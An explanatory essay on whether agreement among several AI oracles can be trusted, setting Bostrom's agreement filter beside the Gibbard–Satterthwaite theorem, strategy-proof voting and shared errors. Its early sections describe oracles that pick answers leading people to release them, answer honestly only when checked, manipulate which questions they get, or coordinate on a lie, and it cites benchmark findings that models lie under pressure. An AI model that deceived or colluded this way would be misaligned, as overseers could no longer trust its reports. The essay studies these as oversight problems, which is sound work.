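# When agreement among several AI oracles can be trusted: the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, strategic answers and shared errors

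## What did Bostrom propose, and how can several oracles agree on something false?

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". It has no physical manipulators, and people communicate with it only through text. A system that may be far more intelligent than its builders should be easier to contain if it can affect the world only through its answers. A pocket calculator is an oracle for arithmetic, but AI safety researchers worry about general oracles, which can answer questions that people cannot answer and often cannot check.

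A guarded oracle can still give false answers. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Bostrom suggested a partial remedy, which is to build several slightly different oracles, ask them all the same question, and show people the answer only if every oracle gives it. Below, "agreement filter" refers to this mechanism, and "silence" refers to what people get when the oracles disagree.

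For example, engineers might ask three oracles, A, B and C, whether a bridge design is safe. Each oracle can report "safe" or "unsafe". The engineers see the answer if all three reports match, and see nothing otherwise.

### Why an oracle might mislead

The simplest reason for a false answer is error. Oracle A may have learned the wrong fatigue strength for a certain steel and so report that a bridge is safe when it will crack. The oracle has no preference for a false answer in this case.

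An oracle might also have an aim that a false answer serves. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, modelled a bad case of this. Their oracle receives a question and picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode, but at least one would eventually lead people to release the oracle, and release carries the highest reward available. An oracle that maximises reward picks that output, whatever the true answer is. The model doesn't estimate how likely such an oracle is, and Armstrong and O'Rourke call their assumptions pessimistic. But it explains why stronger containment would not solve the problem, since the answer itself leads people to release the oracle. In the bridge example, a much milder aim would be enough to produce a false answer. An oracle whose training rewarded it for pleasing engineers might lean towards "safe" because engineers like to hear it.

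Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals. To answer hard questions, it must decide what to find out, how to digest it and which of countless possible responses to select, and all of that is goal-directed work. Katja Grace quotes his argument in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. The argument shows that an oracle needs some goals in order to think, but not that those goals concern the outside world, and Bostrom leaves room for oracles that are closer to tools than to agents. He also points out that even an innocent-looking goal can cause trouble. An oracle built to maximise its accuracy over all the questions it will ever receive has an incentive to manipulate people into asking easy ones. Bostrom suggests instead giving the oracle the goal of answering a single question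 accurately and having it shut down afterwards. The operators then reset it for the next question.

The oracle's motives matter less where people can check its answers. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid whoever supplies it, and a simple program can check it line by line. For answers that take more work to check, Bostrom proposes testing a random sample, which gives grounds for trusting most of the rest. But he notes that a deceptive oracle could answer correctly when it believes people could verify the answer and falsely otherwise. Agreement among oracles would therefore have to help with questions that are hard to verify in advance, such as whether an unbuilt bridge will survive eighty years of traffic.

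### The proposal and its wording

In part of a paragraph on page 147, in chapter 10, Bostrom considers an oracle that slants its answers to manipulate people in favour of a hidden agenda. He writes that building several oracles could "slightly mitigate this threat". Each would have "a slightly different code and a slightly different information base". A "simple mechanism" would compare their answers and show them to people only if they all matched.

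Bostrom thinks any general superintelligence could infer from its knowledge of human society that other oracles exist. But the builders might be able to hide some details of each oracle's construction from the others and prevent them from communicating. It might then be difficult for the oracles to coordinate on a manipulative answer, because there are many ways to depart from the truth and they may not all prefer the same one. The truth is what game theorists call a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. This is a choice that stands out so much that people converge on it even when they cannot communicate, as two friends separated in a strange city might both go to the main station. Bostrom concludes that consensus among the oracles "might be a sign that they gave the true answer".

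Bostrom hedges his claim in that passage ("slightly", "might", "may not"), and two endnotes to the chapter narrow it further. In one, he explains why the method suits oracles better than AIs that act. Many different sequences of actions can achieve a goal almost equally well, so well-meaning agents could differ for no important reason, whereas a well-formulated question has only a few suitable answers, such as "yes" and "no". In the other, he warns that having several oracles review one another's work offers no protection if "all the oracles fail in the same way", as they may if their builders gave them all the same faulty specification of a satisfactory solution.

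The first endnote is in tension with the main argument. It recommends questions with few possible answers, so that honest oracles match, but the argument relies on questions with many possible wrong answers, so that lying oracles don't. If the engineers ask whether the bridge is safe, there is only one false answer, so any two of the three oracles that lie will agree. The engineers could instead ask for the heaviest load the bridge can bear, in tonnes, which allows many wrong answers. But then one honest oracle may report 410 and another 415, and the filter will return no answer. The engineers could compromise, say by offering ten ranges of tonnage to choose from, but much of the reliability that the argument attributed to the oracles would then depend on how the question is worded.

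It is also unclear how different "slightly different" oracles have to be. Armstrong describes nearly the same scheme in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), also starting with slightly different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would work only if all of them happened to tell the same one. But his conditions for making that unlikely are stricter than Bostrom's. The oracles should be "quite different", and in particular they should have different motivations and not know each other's. Small variations on one design, with mostly the same information behind them, may not meet that standard. Armstrong considers this family of checks "probably too uncertain to rely on".

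A clear strength of the mechanism is that every oracle has a veto. A false "safe" reaches the engineers only if every oracle reports it, so any one of them can block it by reporting "unsafe". However, one mistaken or obstructive oracle can also block a true answer. The mechanism also avoids a danger that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe for a different use of several oracles. If operators ask one oracle for the first half of an answer and another for the second half, each half may be harmless while the whole is a dangerous message. An agreement filter avoids this because people never see the reports joined together.

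### Belief, preference and report

What the engineers see depends on each oracle's belief about the bridge, its preference among the possible outcomes, and its report. The possible outcomes are that the engineers see "safe", "unsafe" or nothing. An oracle's belief, preference and report can all differ, and only the report enters the filter.

"Belief" and "preference" are shorthand when applied to a machine, but both words can have a testable meaning. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested language models with two kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt does not push the model to deceive, and if its answer stays consistent across related questions, that answer counts as the model's belief. A second prompt pressures the model to deceive. The test measures honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. An oracle can therefore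 be honest but wrong, or even dishonest but right, if it wrongly believes the bridge unsafe and reports "safe" in order to deceive.

The benchmark contains more than 1,500 hand-written examples in six categories. In one type of example, the model privately receives certain facts and is encouraged to give the user a false account. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which describes the benchmark, reports that even state-of-the-art models readily lie under such pressure. This is good evidence that a model's report can differ from its belief. It is weaker evidence about a model's own aims, because the motive for lying in these tests comes from the prompt.

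Preferences are harder to observe, and they need not be sinister to matter. Suppose all three oracles believe that the bridge is unsafe.

- Oracle A wants the bridge built. It would most like the engineers to see "safe", and would rather they saw nothing than "unsafe". It reports "safe".
- Oracle B wants the engineers to have the truth, and would rather they saw nothing than a falsehood. It reports "unsafe", and the filter shows nothing.
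- Oracle C also likes the truth best, but its training rewarded it whenever an answer appeared on the screen, so it ranks silence last. If it expects the other two to report "safe", its best move is to report "safe" as well.

C gives a false report because of how it ranks the outcomes and what it guesses about the other oracles, not because it wants to deceive anyone about bridges. Voting theory studies situations like this, where a rule turns several participants' reports into one outcome and some participants may gain by misreporting.

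### Four ways to arrive at the same answer

Suppose the filter shows "safe", so the engineers know that all three oracles reported this. That could have happened in at least four ways.

| Why all three report "safe" | Is the bridge safe? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is true | Yes | Each oracle worked it out and reported it |
| Chance | No | Each oracle made its own, unrelated mistake |
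| Shared error | No | One common cause misled all three |
| Coordinated answer | Perhaps | Each oracle reported what it expected the others to report |

Chance is the least worrying of these. If each oracle is wrong about one design in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong about one design in a thousand. With only two possible answers, three wrong answers always match. If the engineers offer ten ranges of tonnage instead, and mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, all three oracles will give the same wrong answer for about one design in 81,000. Bostrom's mechanism therefore works well against independent error, and works better as the number of possible wrong answers grows.

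That arithmetic fails when the mistakes have a common source. If all three oracles learned the strength of the steel from the same faulty handbook, the second and third reports add almost nothing to the first. Allowing more possible answers does not help either, because the handbook leads every oracle to the same wrong tonnage. Each oracle could pass a perfect test of honesty, and the engineers would still see a false "safe". Bostrom's "slightly different information base" is meant to guard against manipulative agreement. How well it also guards against shared errors depends on whether the handbook happens to be among the differences.

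Oracles can give a coordinated answer without exchanging messages if each can predict what the others will say. If A, B and C all want the bridge built, and each has reason to think that the others want it too, then "safe" is as obvious an answer to coordinate on as the truth. The claim that oracles will agree on the truth but not on a lie depends on their aims differing enough to make different lies attractive. Similar systems with similar training may well prefer the same lie. A coordinated answer can also be true, and Bostrom himself argues that oracles unable to settle on a lie will fall back on the truth because it is salient. But the engineers cannot tell whether the oracles have coordinated on the truth or on a lie.

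Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued for using many specialised AI systems in place of one powerful agent, is much more optimistic about preventing collusion. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), adapted from an earlier report of his, he lists conditions that make collusion easier: few participants, similar histories and objectives, free communication, repeated decisions that the participants can observe, common knowledge of all this, and a scheme that survives a few defectors. The reverse conditions make collusion fragile. The agreement filter meets some of these. A single dissenting oracle is enough to block an answer, the oracles cannot communicate freely if the barriers hold, and resetting them after each question removes much of the repetition. But three oracles is a small number, and slight variants of one design are similar almost by definition. Drexler's confidence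 depends on systems having diverse knowledge and adversarial roles, with some proposing answers and others looking for faults, whereas Bostrom's oracles all do the same job. Even systems that cannot collude may agree on something false because they learned it from the same source.

The nearest equivalents today are products that put one question to several language models and compare the results. Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced a Model Council that runs a query through three models at once. According to CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem*, a further model then writes a single answer and marks where the three agree and where they diverge. Microsoft announced a similar feature, Council, in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026). According to Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)*,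 it produces two independent reports from different models, for example GPT and Claude, with a cover letter on their agreements and disagreements. Both products show people the disagreements that Bostrom's mechanism would hide, so neither is strictly an agreement filter. But both encourage readers to treat agreement as a reason for confidence, and researchers can measure how often such models are wrong together.

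The engineers have only the three reports, all of which say the bridge is safe. They cannot see what the oracles believed, what outcome each preferred, or whether all three relied on the same bad figure. When does agreement among the oracles give the engineers good reason to think the bridge is safe?

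## What does the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem prove?

Oracle C reported "safe" about a bridge it believed unsafe, because it ranked silence last and expected the other two oracles to report "safe". Voters can also misreport their preferences to avoid the outcome they rank last. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* (Conitzer and Walsh, 2016) gives an example with three voters and three alternatives, a, b and c. Under the plurality rule, each voter names one alternative and the one with the most votes wins, with ties broken alphabetically. Voter 1 will vote for a and voter 2 for b. Voter 3 likes c best, then b, then a. If voter 3 votes for c, each alternative has one vote and the tie goes to a, voter 3's last choice. If voter 3 votes for b instead, b wins by two votes to one.

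Voting theorists call this manipulation. They use it as a technical term and mean no reproach by it.

Voters can manipulate not only plurality, whose ballot has no room for a second choice, but also rules that collect full rankings. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the alternatives. With three alternatives, a first place earns 2 points, a second place earns 1 and a last place earns 0. Suppose two voters rank b first, c second and a last, while three others rank c first, b second and a last. Then c wins by 8 points to 7. If one of b's two supporters dishonestly moves c to last place, c drops to 7 points and the alphabetical tie-break makes b the winner.

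Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) that no other voting rule solves the problem, except for a few that hardly anyone would want. The economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the same result and published it in 1975.

### The theorem

A social choice function takes each voter's complete ranking of the alternatives and returns one alternative as the winner. The theorem concerns three properties of such functions.

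- The rule is onto if every alternative wins for at least one combination of rankings.
- It is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get an outcome they prefer by submitting a false ranking. In symbols, let L be the list of everyone's true rankings and f(L) the winner. If voter i replaces the true ranking Lᵢ with any other ranking, and nobody else changes anything, the new winner is never one that Lᵢ places above f(L). This must hold for every voter and every list L.
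- It is dictatorial if there is one fixed voter whose favourite always wins.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is that every onto, strategy-proof rule is dictatorial when there are at least three alternatives and voters may submit any ranking of them.

The onto condition matters only because it ensures that at least three outcomes are possible. Candidates who can never win don't affect whether the theorem applies. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, mention a 2010 New York State Senate election in which a dead man on the ballot received 828 votes. If three living candidates could have won, the theorem would have applied to them.

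Asking voters for something other than a ranking, such as marks out of ten, does not avoid the problem. Gibbard showed this in 1973 by proving a more general theorem about what he called game forms. In a game form, each participant picks one report from a list of permitted reports, and a fixed table gives the outcome for every combination. The reports can be rankings, marks, single words or whole essays. A participant's report is dominant if it is at least as good for them as any other report, whatever the other participants report. Vlek's *Allan Gibbard* gives the two definitions that the theorem needs. A game form is "straightforward" if every participant has a dominant report for every preference they might have. A participant is a dictator if, for each possible outcome, they have a report that forces it. Gibbard's theorem is that every straightforward game form with at least three possible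 outcomes has a dictator.

This version of the theorem concerns whether participants can choose their best report without guessing what the others will do. Unless there is a dictator or fewer than three outcomes, some participant will sometimes have to guess. This version cannot be stated in terms of honesty, because it is unclear what an honest mark out of ten would be.

The general theorem follows from the one about rankings. Any straightforward game form with three or more outcomes can be turned into a social choice function by adding a machine that takes a ranking from each participant and submits the dominant report for that ranking. This function is strategy-proof, because lying to the machine only makes it submit a different report, which is never better than the dominant one.

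Every outcome x also remains possible. If we start from reports that produce x and replace them one at a time with the dominant report of somebody who likes x best, the outcome stays x at each step, because otherwise that person would have done better with the old report. So the ranking theorem applies, and some participant is a dictator when everyone uses the machine.

That participant is also a dictator without the machine. Suppose the dictator submits the dominant report for a ranking with x on top, but the others' reports produce a different outcome, y. If we replace the others' reports, one at a time, with dominant reports for rankings with y on top, the outcome stays y. But every report is now one the machine would submit, and the dictator's favourite is x, so the outcome must be x, which is a contradiction.

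### Why a strategy-proof rule must have a dictator

Gibbard's proof relied on Arrow's theorem, an earlier impossibility result about combining rankings. *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a proof that needs no other theorem. The proof first shows that any strategy-proof and onto rule must have two further properties.

One is monotonicity, which means that if a wins and voters then change their rankings, a still wins as long as no voter has moved it below an option they used to rank it above. To see why a strategy-proof rule must be monotonic, suppose one voter makes such a change and the winner switches from a to b. The old ranking must place a above b, because otherwise a voter whose true ranking it was would gain by submitting the new one. The new ranking must then also place a above b, so a voter whose true ranking is the new one would gain by submitting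 the old one and getting a. This contradicts strategy-proofness, so the winner cannot have switched. If several voters change their rankings, the same argument applies to each in turn.

The other property is Pareto efficiency, which here means only that an alternative wins if everybody ranks it first. Since the rule is onto, any alternative *a* wins for some combination of rankings. By monotonicity, *a* still wins if everybody moves it to the top of their ranking, and rearranging the alternatives below it doesn't change the result.

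The rest of the proof finds the dictator. Suppose everyone ranks a first and b last, so that a wins. We raise b one place at a time in voter 1's ranking until it reaches the top, then do the same for voter 2, and so on. While b is still below a in a voter's ranking, raising it cannot stop a from winning. When b passes a, either a still wins or b does. A third alternative cannot win, because it would still win if b were moved back below a, and we know a wins there. By the end everyone ranks b first, so b wins. The winner must therefore have switched from a to b at some voter, and this pivotal voter turns out to be the dictator.

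Suppose there are three voters and three alternatives, and the pivotal voter is voter 2. The table lists rankings from best to worst.

| Row | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b a c | a b c | a c b | a |
| 2 | b a c | b a c | a c b | b |
| 3 | b c a | b a c | c a b | b |
| 4 | b c a | a b c | c a b | a |
| 5 | c b a | a c b | c a b | a |
| 6 | c b a | a c b | c b a | a |

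Rows 1 and 2 show the rankings just before and after voter 2 moves b above a. In the other rows, a gradually falls in the rankings of voters 1 and 3.

- **Row 3** lowers a for voters 1 and 3. Nobody has moved b relative to anything else, so b still wins.
- **Row 4** puts a back above b for voter 2. This can only leave b as the winner or make a the winner. But b stands exactly as it did in row 1, so if b won here it would have won there too, and it did not. So a wins.
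- **Row 5** moves c above b for voters 1 and 2. Nobody has moved a relative to anything else, so a still wins.
- **Row 6** lowers a below b for voter 3, so the winner is now either a or b. Everyone ranks c above b. If b won, it would also have to win after every voter raised c to first place, which would violate Pareto efficiency. So a wins.

In row 6, voter 2 ranks a first, everybody else ranks it last, and a wins. Any other combination of rankings in which voter 2 ranks a first is at least as favourable to a, so by monotonicity a wins whenever voter 2 ranks it first. With more voters, those before the pivotal voter change their rankings as voter 1 does, and those after change theirs as voter 3 does. Any further alternatives start between a and b, as c does, and in row 3 everyone except the pivotal voter ranks a below them too. The other rows need no change.

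The same argument works for every alternative, so each one has a voter who can always make it win by ranking it first. Suppose one voter could do this for a and a different voter could do it for b. If the first ranked a first and the second ranked b first, both alternatives would have to win, but only one can. The same voter must therefore control every alternative, which makes that voter a dictator.

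### Dropping the conditions one at a time

With only two possible outcomes, majority rule is strategy-proof and has no dictator. Voting for the alternative you like less can only help it win. The proof doesn't apply here because rows 5 and 6 need a third alternative to rule out b. This exception requires that only two alternatives can win, even if voters happen to care about only two of them.

The theorem also assumes that voters may hold any ranking, which is often unrealistic. Suppose five residents of a 20-kilometre road are deciding where to put a bus stop. Each has a favourite spot and likes the stop less the further it is from there in either direction. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked. Under the median rule, all five name their favourite spots and the stop goes at the middle one. If the favourites are at kilometres 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, the stop goes at kilometre 4.

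The resident who wants kilometre 7 would like to pull the stop closer. Reporting 9 or 20 changes nothing, because 4 is still the middle value, and reporting 3 would move the stop to 3, which is worse. Likewise, the resident who wants kilometre 2 can report 0 without effect, or report 5 and move the stop further away. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2023) gives the general argument. A voter on one side of the median who exaggerates changes nothing, and one who reports a favourite on the other side either changes nothing or makes the result worse for themselves. Using the average instead of the median would be a mistake, because the resident who wants kilometre 7 could move the stop from 4.6, the average of the five honest reports, to exactly 7 by reporting 19.

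The median rule works only if voters' preferences really are single-peaked. A resident who lives at kilometre 9, often visits a parent at kilometre 2 and has no use for a stop at 7 does not have such preferences. If this resident replaces the one who wanted kilometre 4, the honest reports are 1, 2, 7, 9 and 9, and the stop goes at 7. By reporting 2 instead of 9, the new resident moves the stop to 2 and gains. Conitzer and Walsh point out that rejecting ballots that are not single-peaked doesn't help, because it would only force such voters to misreport.

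Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules in which the ballots determine each alternative's probability of winning. A voter's ranking of the alternatives does not always determine which probabilities the voter prefers. Someone who ranks a above b above c may or may not prefer b to an even chance of a or c. If the three are worth 3, 2 and 0 to the voter, b is better than the gamble, which is worth 1.5 on average, but if b is worth only 1, the gamble is better. Gibbard therefore called a rule strategy-proof only if an honest ballot gives the voter the best average result for every set of values that fits the voter's ranking.

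Some rules pass this test. One, called random dictatorship, draws a ballot at random and chooses whatever it ranks first. Another draws two alternatives at random and uses the ballots to decide between them by majority vote. Gibbard himself called such schemes unattractive. If 99 of 100 voters agree on an alternative, random dictatorship still gives the remaining voter a 1 per cent chance of imposing something that everyone else hates. With three alternatives, the second rule leaves out each one a third of the time, even if every voter ranks it first.

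He then proved that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a random mixture of rules that each either depend on a single voter's ballot or allow only two alternatives to win. If there are at least three alternatives, and the rule must never choose an alternative when everyone prefers some other one, the only rules left are those that pick a dictator at random. Random dictatorship is fair to the voters, since each has the same chance of deciding, but it ignores every ballot except one and so loses the benefit of asking several people.

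Ties are another possible loophole, because the theorem assumes that the rule always returns exactly one winner, and most real rules sometimes produce a tie. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, asked whether a rule that allowed even rare ties could be strategy-proof. They first had to decide when a voter gains from replacing one set of tied winners with another, since voters may disagree about how the tie will be broken. Their example is the US presidential election of 1824, in which no candidate won a majority and the House of Representatives had to choose the president. The House's choice surprised some voters more than others.

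Endriss states their result in terms of two kinds of voter. Optimists judge a set of winners by the member they like best, and pessimists by the member they like least. If there are at least three alternatives, each of which can be the sole winner, and no optimist or pessimist can ever gain by lying, then some voter is a weak dictator, meaning that this voter's favourite is always among the winners. A weak dictator is much less alarming than a dictator. For example, if every alternative that anybody ranks first wins, all the voters are weak dictators and nobody has a reason to lie. But such a rule leaves much of the decision unmade. As Conitzer and Walsh note, adding a fixed procedure that reduces the set to one winner makes the original theorem apply again, or Gibbard's 1977 theorem if the procedure uses chance.

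A rule could also return more information, such as the ranking of all the candidates that hiring committees and recommendation systems often need. It seemed possible that honest voting would be easier to secure there, because a voter whose favourite loses can still influence the order of the rest. Whether it is easier depends on how voters compare rankings. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) assumes that voters want a ranking that disagrees with their own on as few pairs of candidates as possible. A voter whose true ranking is a, b, c would then prefer b, a, c, which gets one pair wrong, to c, a, b, which gets two wrong.

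With three alternatives or fewer, some sensible rules are strategy-proof in this sense. One is the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking with the fewest total disagreements with the voters' rankings. With four or more, Lederer proved that no strategy-proof rule can both treat all voters equally and rank x above y whenever every voter does. The proof covers every even number of voters when there are at least five alternatives, and every multiple of four voters when there are exactly four. A computer search established the two smallest cases, and induction extended the result to the rest. The shortest human-readable proof from the search runs to more than 20 pages, so Lederer also had the whole theorem checked in Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs.

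This is closely related to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but it doesn't lead to dictatorship. Other researchers have found strategy-proof rules that return a ranking and have no dictator, though these rules treat voters unequally. The Kemeny rule satisfies a weaker standard of strategy-proofness for any number of alternatives.

### How often can voters manipulate, and how hard is it?

A rule fails to be strategy-proof if a single voter could gain by lying in a single situation, however unlikely. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), which applies voting theory to AI leaderboards, notes that the theorem leaves open how difficult manipulation is in practice, and traces the study of that question to work from 1989. The theorem also leaves open how often manipulation is possible, how much it achieves and whether it does any harm.

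Three voters ranking three alternatives can produce 216 combinations of rankings. Under plurality, if two voters share a favourite, it wins and nobody can gain by lying. All three favourites differ in 48 combinations, and in 36 of those a voter can gain by lying. Manipulation is therefore possible in one-sixth of all combinations. The proportion falls in larger electorates, where a single vote rarely changes the result. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) note in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* that under plurality with n voters, the proportion is at most about 1/√n, up to a constant factor, if all rankings are equally likely.

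Manipulation doesn't always make the outcome worse for the group, either. Endriss gives a simplified version of the 2000 presidential election in Florida, in which 49 per cent of voters rank Bush first, 40 per cent Gore and 11 per cent Nader. Nader's supporters prefer Gore to Bush. If everyone votes honestly, Bush wins, although 51 per cent would rather have Gore. If Nader's supporters vote for Gore, the majority gets the candidate it prefers. (This takes many voters acting together, whereas the theorem concerns one voter acting alone.)

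Conitzer and Walsh still think there are good reasons to want honest ballots. When people vote strategically, a popular alternative can lose because everyone expects it to lose, and nobody will find out how popular it was. Well-informed voters also have more influence, and everybody spends effort on guessing how others will vote. The loss of information matters most when the ballots are supposed to reveal what the participants know.

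*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures the advantage of lying by counting the extra copies of a voter's honest ballot that it would take, in the worst case, to guarantee that voter a result at least as good as the best lie. In the opening example the answer is one, because with a second honest ballot like voter 3's, c has two votes and wins. With 4 candidates and 1,001 voters, a lie can be worth 500 honest votes under plurality and 1,000 under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, but never more than 2 under the Borda count. In general, the figure for Borda is the number of candidates minus two, however many voters there are. Berker and colleagues also proved that no rule that treats voters equally and lets every candidate win can guarantee a lower figure for electorates of every size. This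 extends the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a lie can help a voter but not how much it can help.

Another defence is to use a voting rule under which profitable lies exist but are hard to find. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) began this work in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*. They first showed that many familiar rules offer no such protection. A manipulator who knows the other ballots and wants c to win can put c first, then fill each lower place with any candidate that can go there without beating c. This simple method finds a successful ballot, if one exists, under plurality, Borda and several other rules.

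They then found a voting rule for which the method fails. It ranks candidates by how many others they beat in two-way contests, and breaks ties by adding up the scores of the candidates they beat, as some chess tournaments do. Under this rule, moving a favourite up the ballot can also raise a rival's score. Deciding whether a successful false ballot exists is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in a large class called NP. No known method solves these hardest problems quickly in every case. John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved a similar result for instant-runoff voting in 1991.

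These results are weaker than they look because they depend on a growing number of alternatives. With only a few, a manipulator can try every ballot, since three alternatives allow only 6 rankings and five allow 120. The results also concern the worst case, so most elections could still be easy to manipulate. Conitzer and Walsh report that one method often found manipulations of instant-runoff voting quickly, even with hundreds of alternatives.

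To test whether some other rule could make manipulation hard in nearly every election, researchers have proved theorems about how common profitable lies must be. These theorems assume that every ranking is equally likely. They measure a rule's distance from being strategy-proof by ε, the share of ranking combinations in which the winner would have to change to make the rule strategy-proof, or nearly so. For three alternatives and n voters, Friedgut and colleagues considered a randomly chosen voter who replaces an honest ranking with a random one. If the rule treats all alternatives alike, the chance that the voter gains is at least a constant times ε²/n. So a voter who tries lies at random will not need an extremely large number of attempts to find one that works.

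With three alternatives, a voter has only six ballots to try, so the important case was four or more. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) settled it in *The Geometry of Manipulation* for rules that treat all alternatives alike. With q alternatives, where q is at least four, somebody can manipulate in a proportion of at least ε²/(10⁴n³q³⁰) of situations. Mossel and Rácz later extended the result to rules that don't treat all alternatives alike, but with an even smaller bound.

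These figures are useless as estimates for small groups. With three voters and four alternatives, the bound of Isaksson and colleagues is below one in 10²³. The bound matters because, as elections grow, it falls only as a fixed power of the number of voters and alternatives, whereas the number of possible ballots grows far faster. Both papers therefore conclude that complexity cannot hide manipulation completely.

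Profitable lies may still be hard to find in some cases. Friedgut and colleagues point out that real rankings are not equally likely, and that perhaps only a few voters can easily find a profitable lie. Not knowing the other ballots can also keep voters honest. Endriss mentions that a rule that elects whichever alternative the fewest voters rank last is strategy-proof if voters know only who would win. More generally, a rule is strategy-proof only if honesty is best whatever the others do, so a rule can fail to be strategy-proof even if honesty is best on average for a voter who doesn't know the other ballots.

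Computational difficulty is a poor defence against manipulation if the voters are machines built to answer hard questions. In *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained small neural networks to vote in elections with 5 to 21 voters, without showing them all the other ballots. Even these simple systems learned to gain by lying, though how much they gained varied greatly between voting rules. According to *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 study used more than 100,000 networks and found the Borda count relatively easy to manipulate and instant-runoff voting relatively hard. So although Borda limits how much a voter can gain by lying in a large electorate, it is also one of the rules under which it is easiest to learn a lie that helps.

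Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have designed a similar test for language models. It gives a model the voting rule, all the other ballots and a ranking to treat as its own, and a program checks every ballot the model could have cast. This separates models that miss a lie that would help them from models that lie when no lie would help. The paper sets out the test with 600 elections but reports no scores for language models.

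## Does the theorem apply to oracles asked for facts?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about voters who want different candidates to win, whereas the engineers are asking a factual question. The theorem that Gibbard proved for game forms still covers the agreement filter, because the filter fixes what the engineers see for each set of answers and leaves open what the oracles want. Majority rule is strategy-proof when only two outcomes are possible, but the filter has three even for a yes-or-no question: when the engineers ask "Is the bridge safe?", they may see "yes", "no" or nothing.

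No oracle is a dictator under the filter, because none can make "yes" appear unless the others report it too. Gibbard's theorem therefore implies that an oracle has no dominant report for at least one ranking of yes, no and silence. There are only six rankings, so we can check them all.

### Two oracles and six rankings

Suppose there are two oracles, A and B. Whether B reports "yes" or "no", A can only choose between that answer and silence. A's best report depends on how A ranks the outcomes.

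| A's ranking, best to worst | Best report if B reports "yes" | Best report if B reports "no" | Dominant report |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, silence, no | "yes" | "yes" | "yes" |
| no, silence, yes | "no" | "no" | "no" |
| yes, no, silence | "yes" | "no" | none |
| no, yes, silence | "yes" | "no" | none |
| silence, yes, no | "no" | "yes" | none |
| silence, no, yes | "no" | "yes" | none |

Only the two rankings with silence in the middle have a dominant report. An oracle that ranks silence last does best by matching the other oracle, so it reports whatever it expects the other to report. Suppose both oracles rank "no" first, "yes" second and silence last, and each expects the other to report "yes". Both will then report "yes", and the engineers will see that answer even though both oracles rank "no" higher. Neither oracle could have done better by changing its report alone.

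An oracle that ranks silence first has the opposite problem. It does best by contradicting the other oracle, so it has to guess what the other will answer.

Adding more oracles doesn't change the table. If the others disagree, the engineers see nothing no matter what A reports. If the others all agree, A is in the same position as if B were the only other oracle.

### Letting an oracle decline to answer

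The engineers can easily fix the problem in the last two rows of the table by allowing a third report, "no answer", and showing "yes" or "no" only if every oracle gives that answer. An oracle that ranks silence first can then always get it by reporting "no answer".

This version of the filter is equivalent to a median rule. The rule places the three outcomes on a line in the order yes, silence, no, and counts "no answer" as a vote for silence. With two oracles, it adds one fixed vote for silence and takes the middle of the three votes. The result is "yes" if both oracles report "yes", "no" if both report "no", and silence otherwise. With n oracles, the engineers need n − 1 fixed votes for silence, so that an answer is in the middle only if all n oracles report it.

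The median rule is strategy-proof if preferences are single-peaked, which on this line means that no oracle ranks silence last. We can check this directly:

- **Yes, silence, no.** If the others all report "yes", reporting "yes" gets this oracle its favourite outcome. If they all report "no", it gets silence, which is the best it can do. Otherwise the outcome is silence whatever it reports. So "yes" is dominant, and "no" is dominant for the reverse ranking by the same argument.
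- **Silence first.** "No answer" always produces silence, so it is dominant.
- **Silence last.** This oracle still has to match the others, and "no answer" only guarantees its worst outcome. It has no dominant report.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules under which voters with single-peaked preferences report only their favourites. The strategy-proof rules that treat all voters alike are medians of the voters' favourites and some fixed votes. The standard name for these fixed votes is phantom voters (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021, *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*).

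The engineers can choose where to put the fixed votes. With three oracles and two fixed votes, their options include the following.

| Fixed votes | "Yes" appears if | "No" appears if |
|---|---|---|
| silence, silence | all three report "yes" | all three report "no" |
| silence, no | all three report "yes" | at least two report "no" |
| no, no | all three report "yes" | at least one reports "no" |

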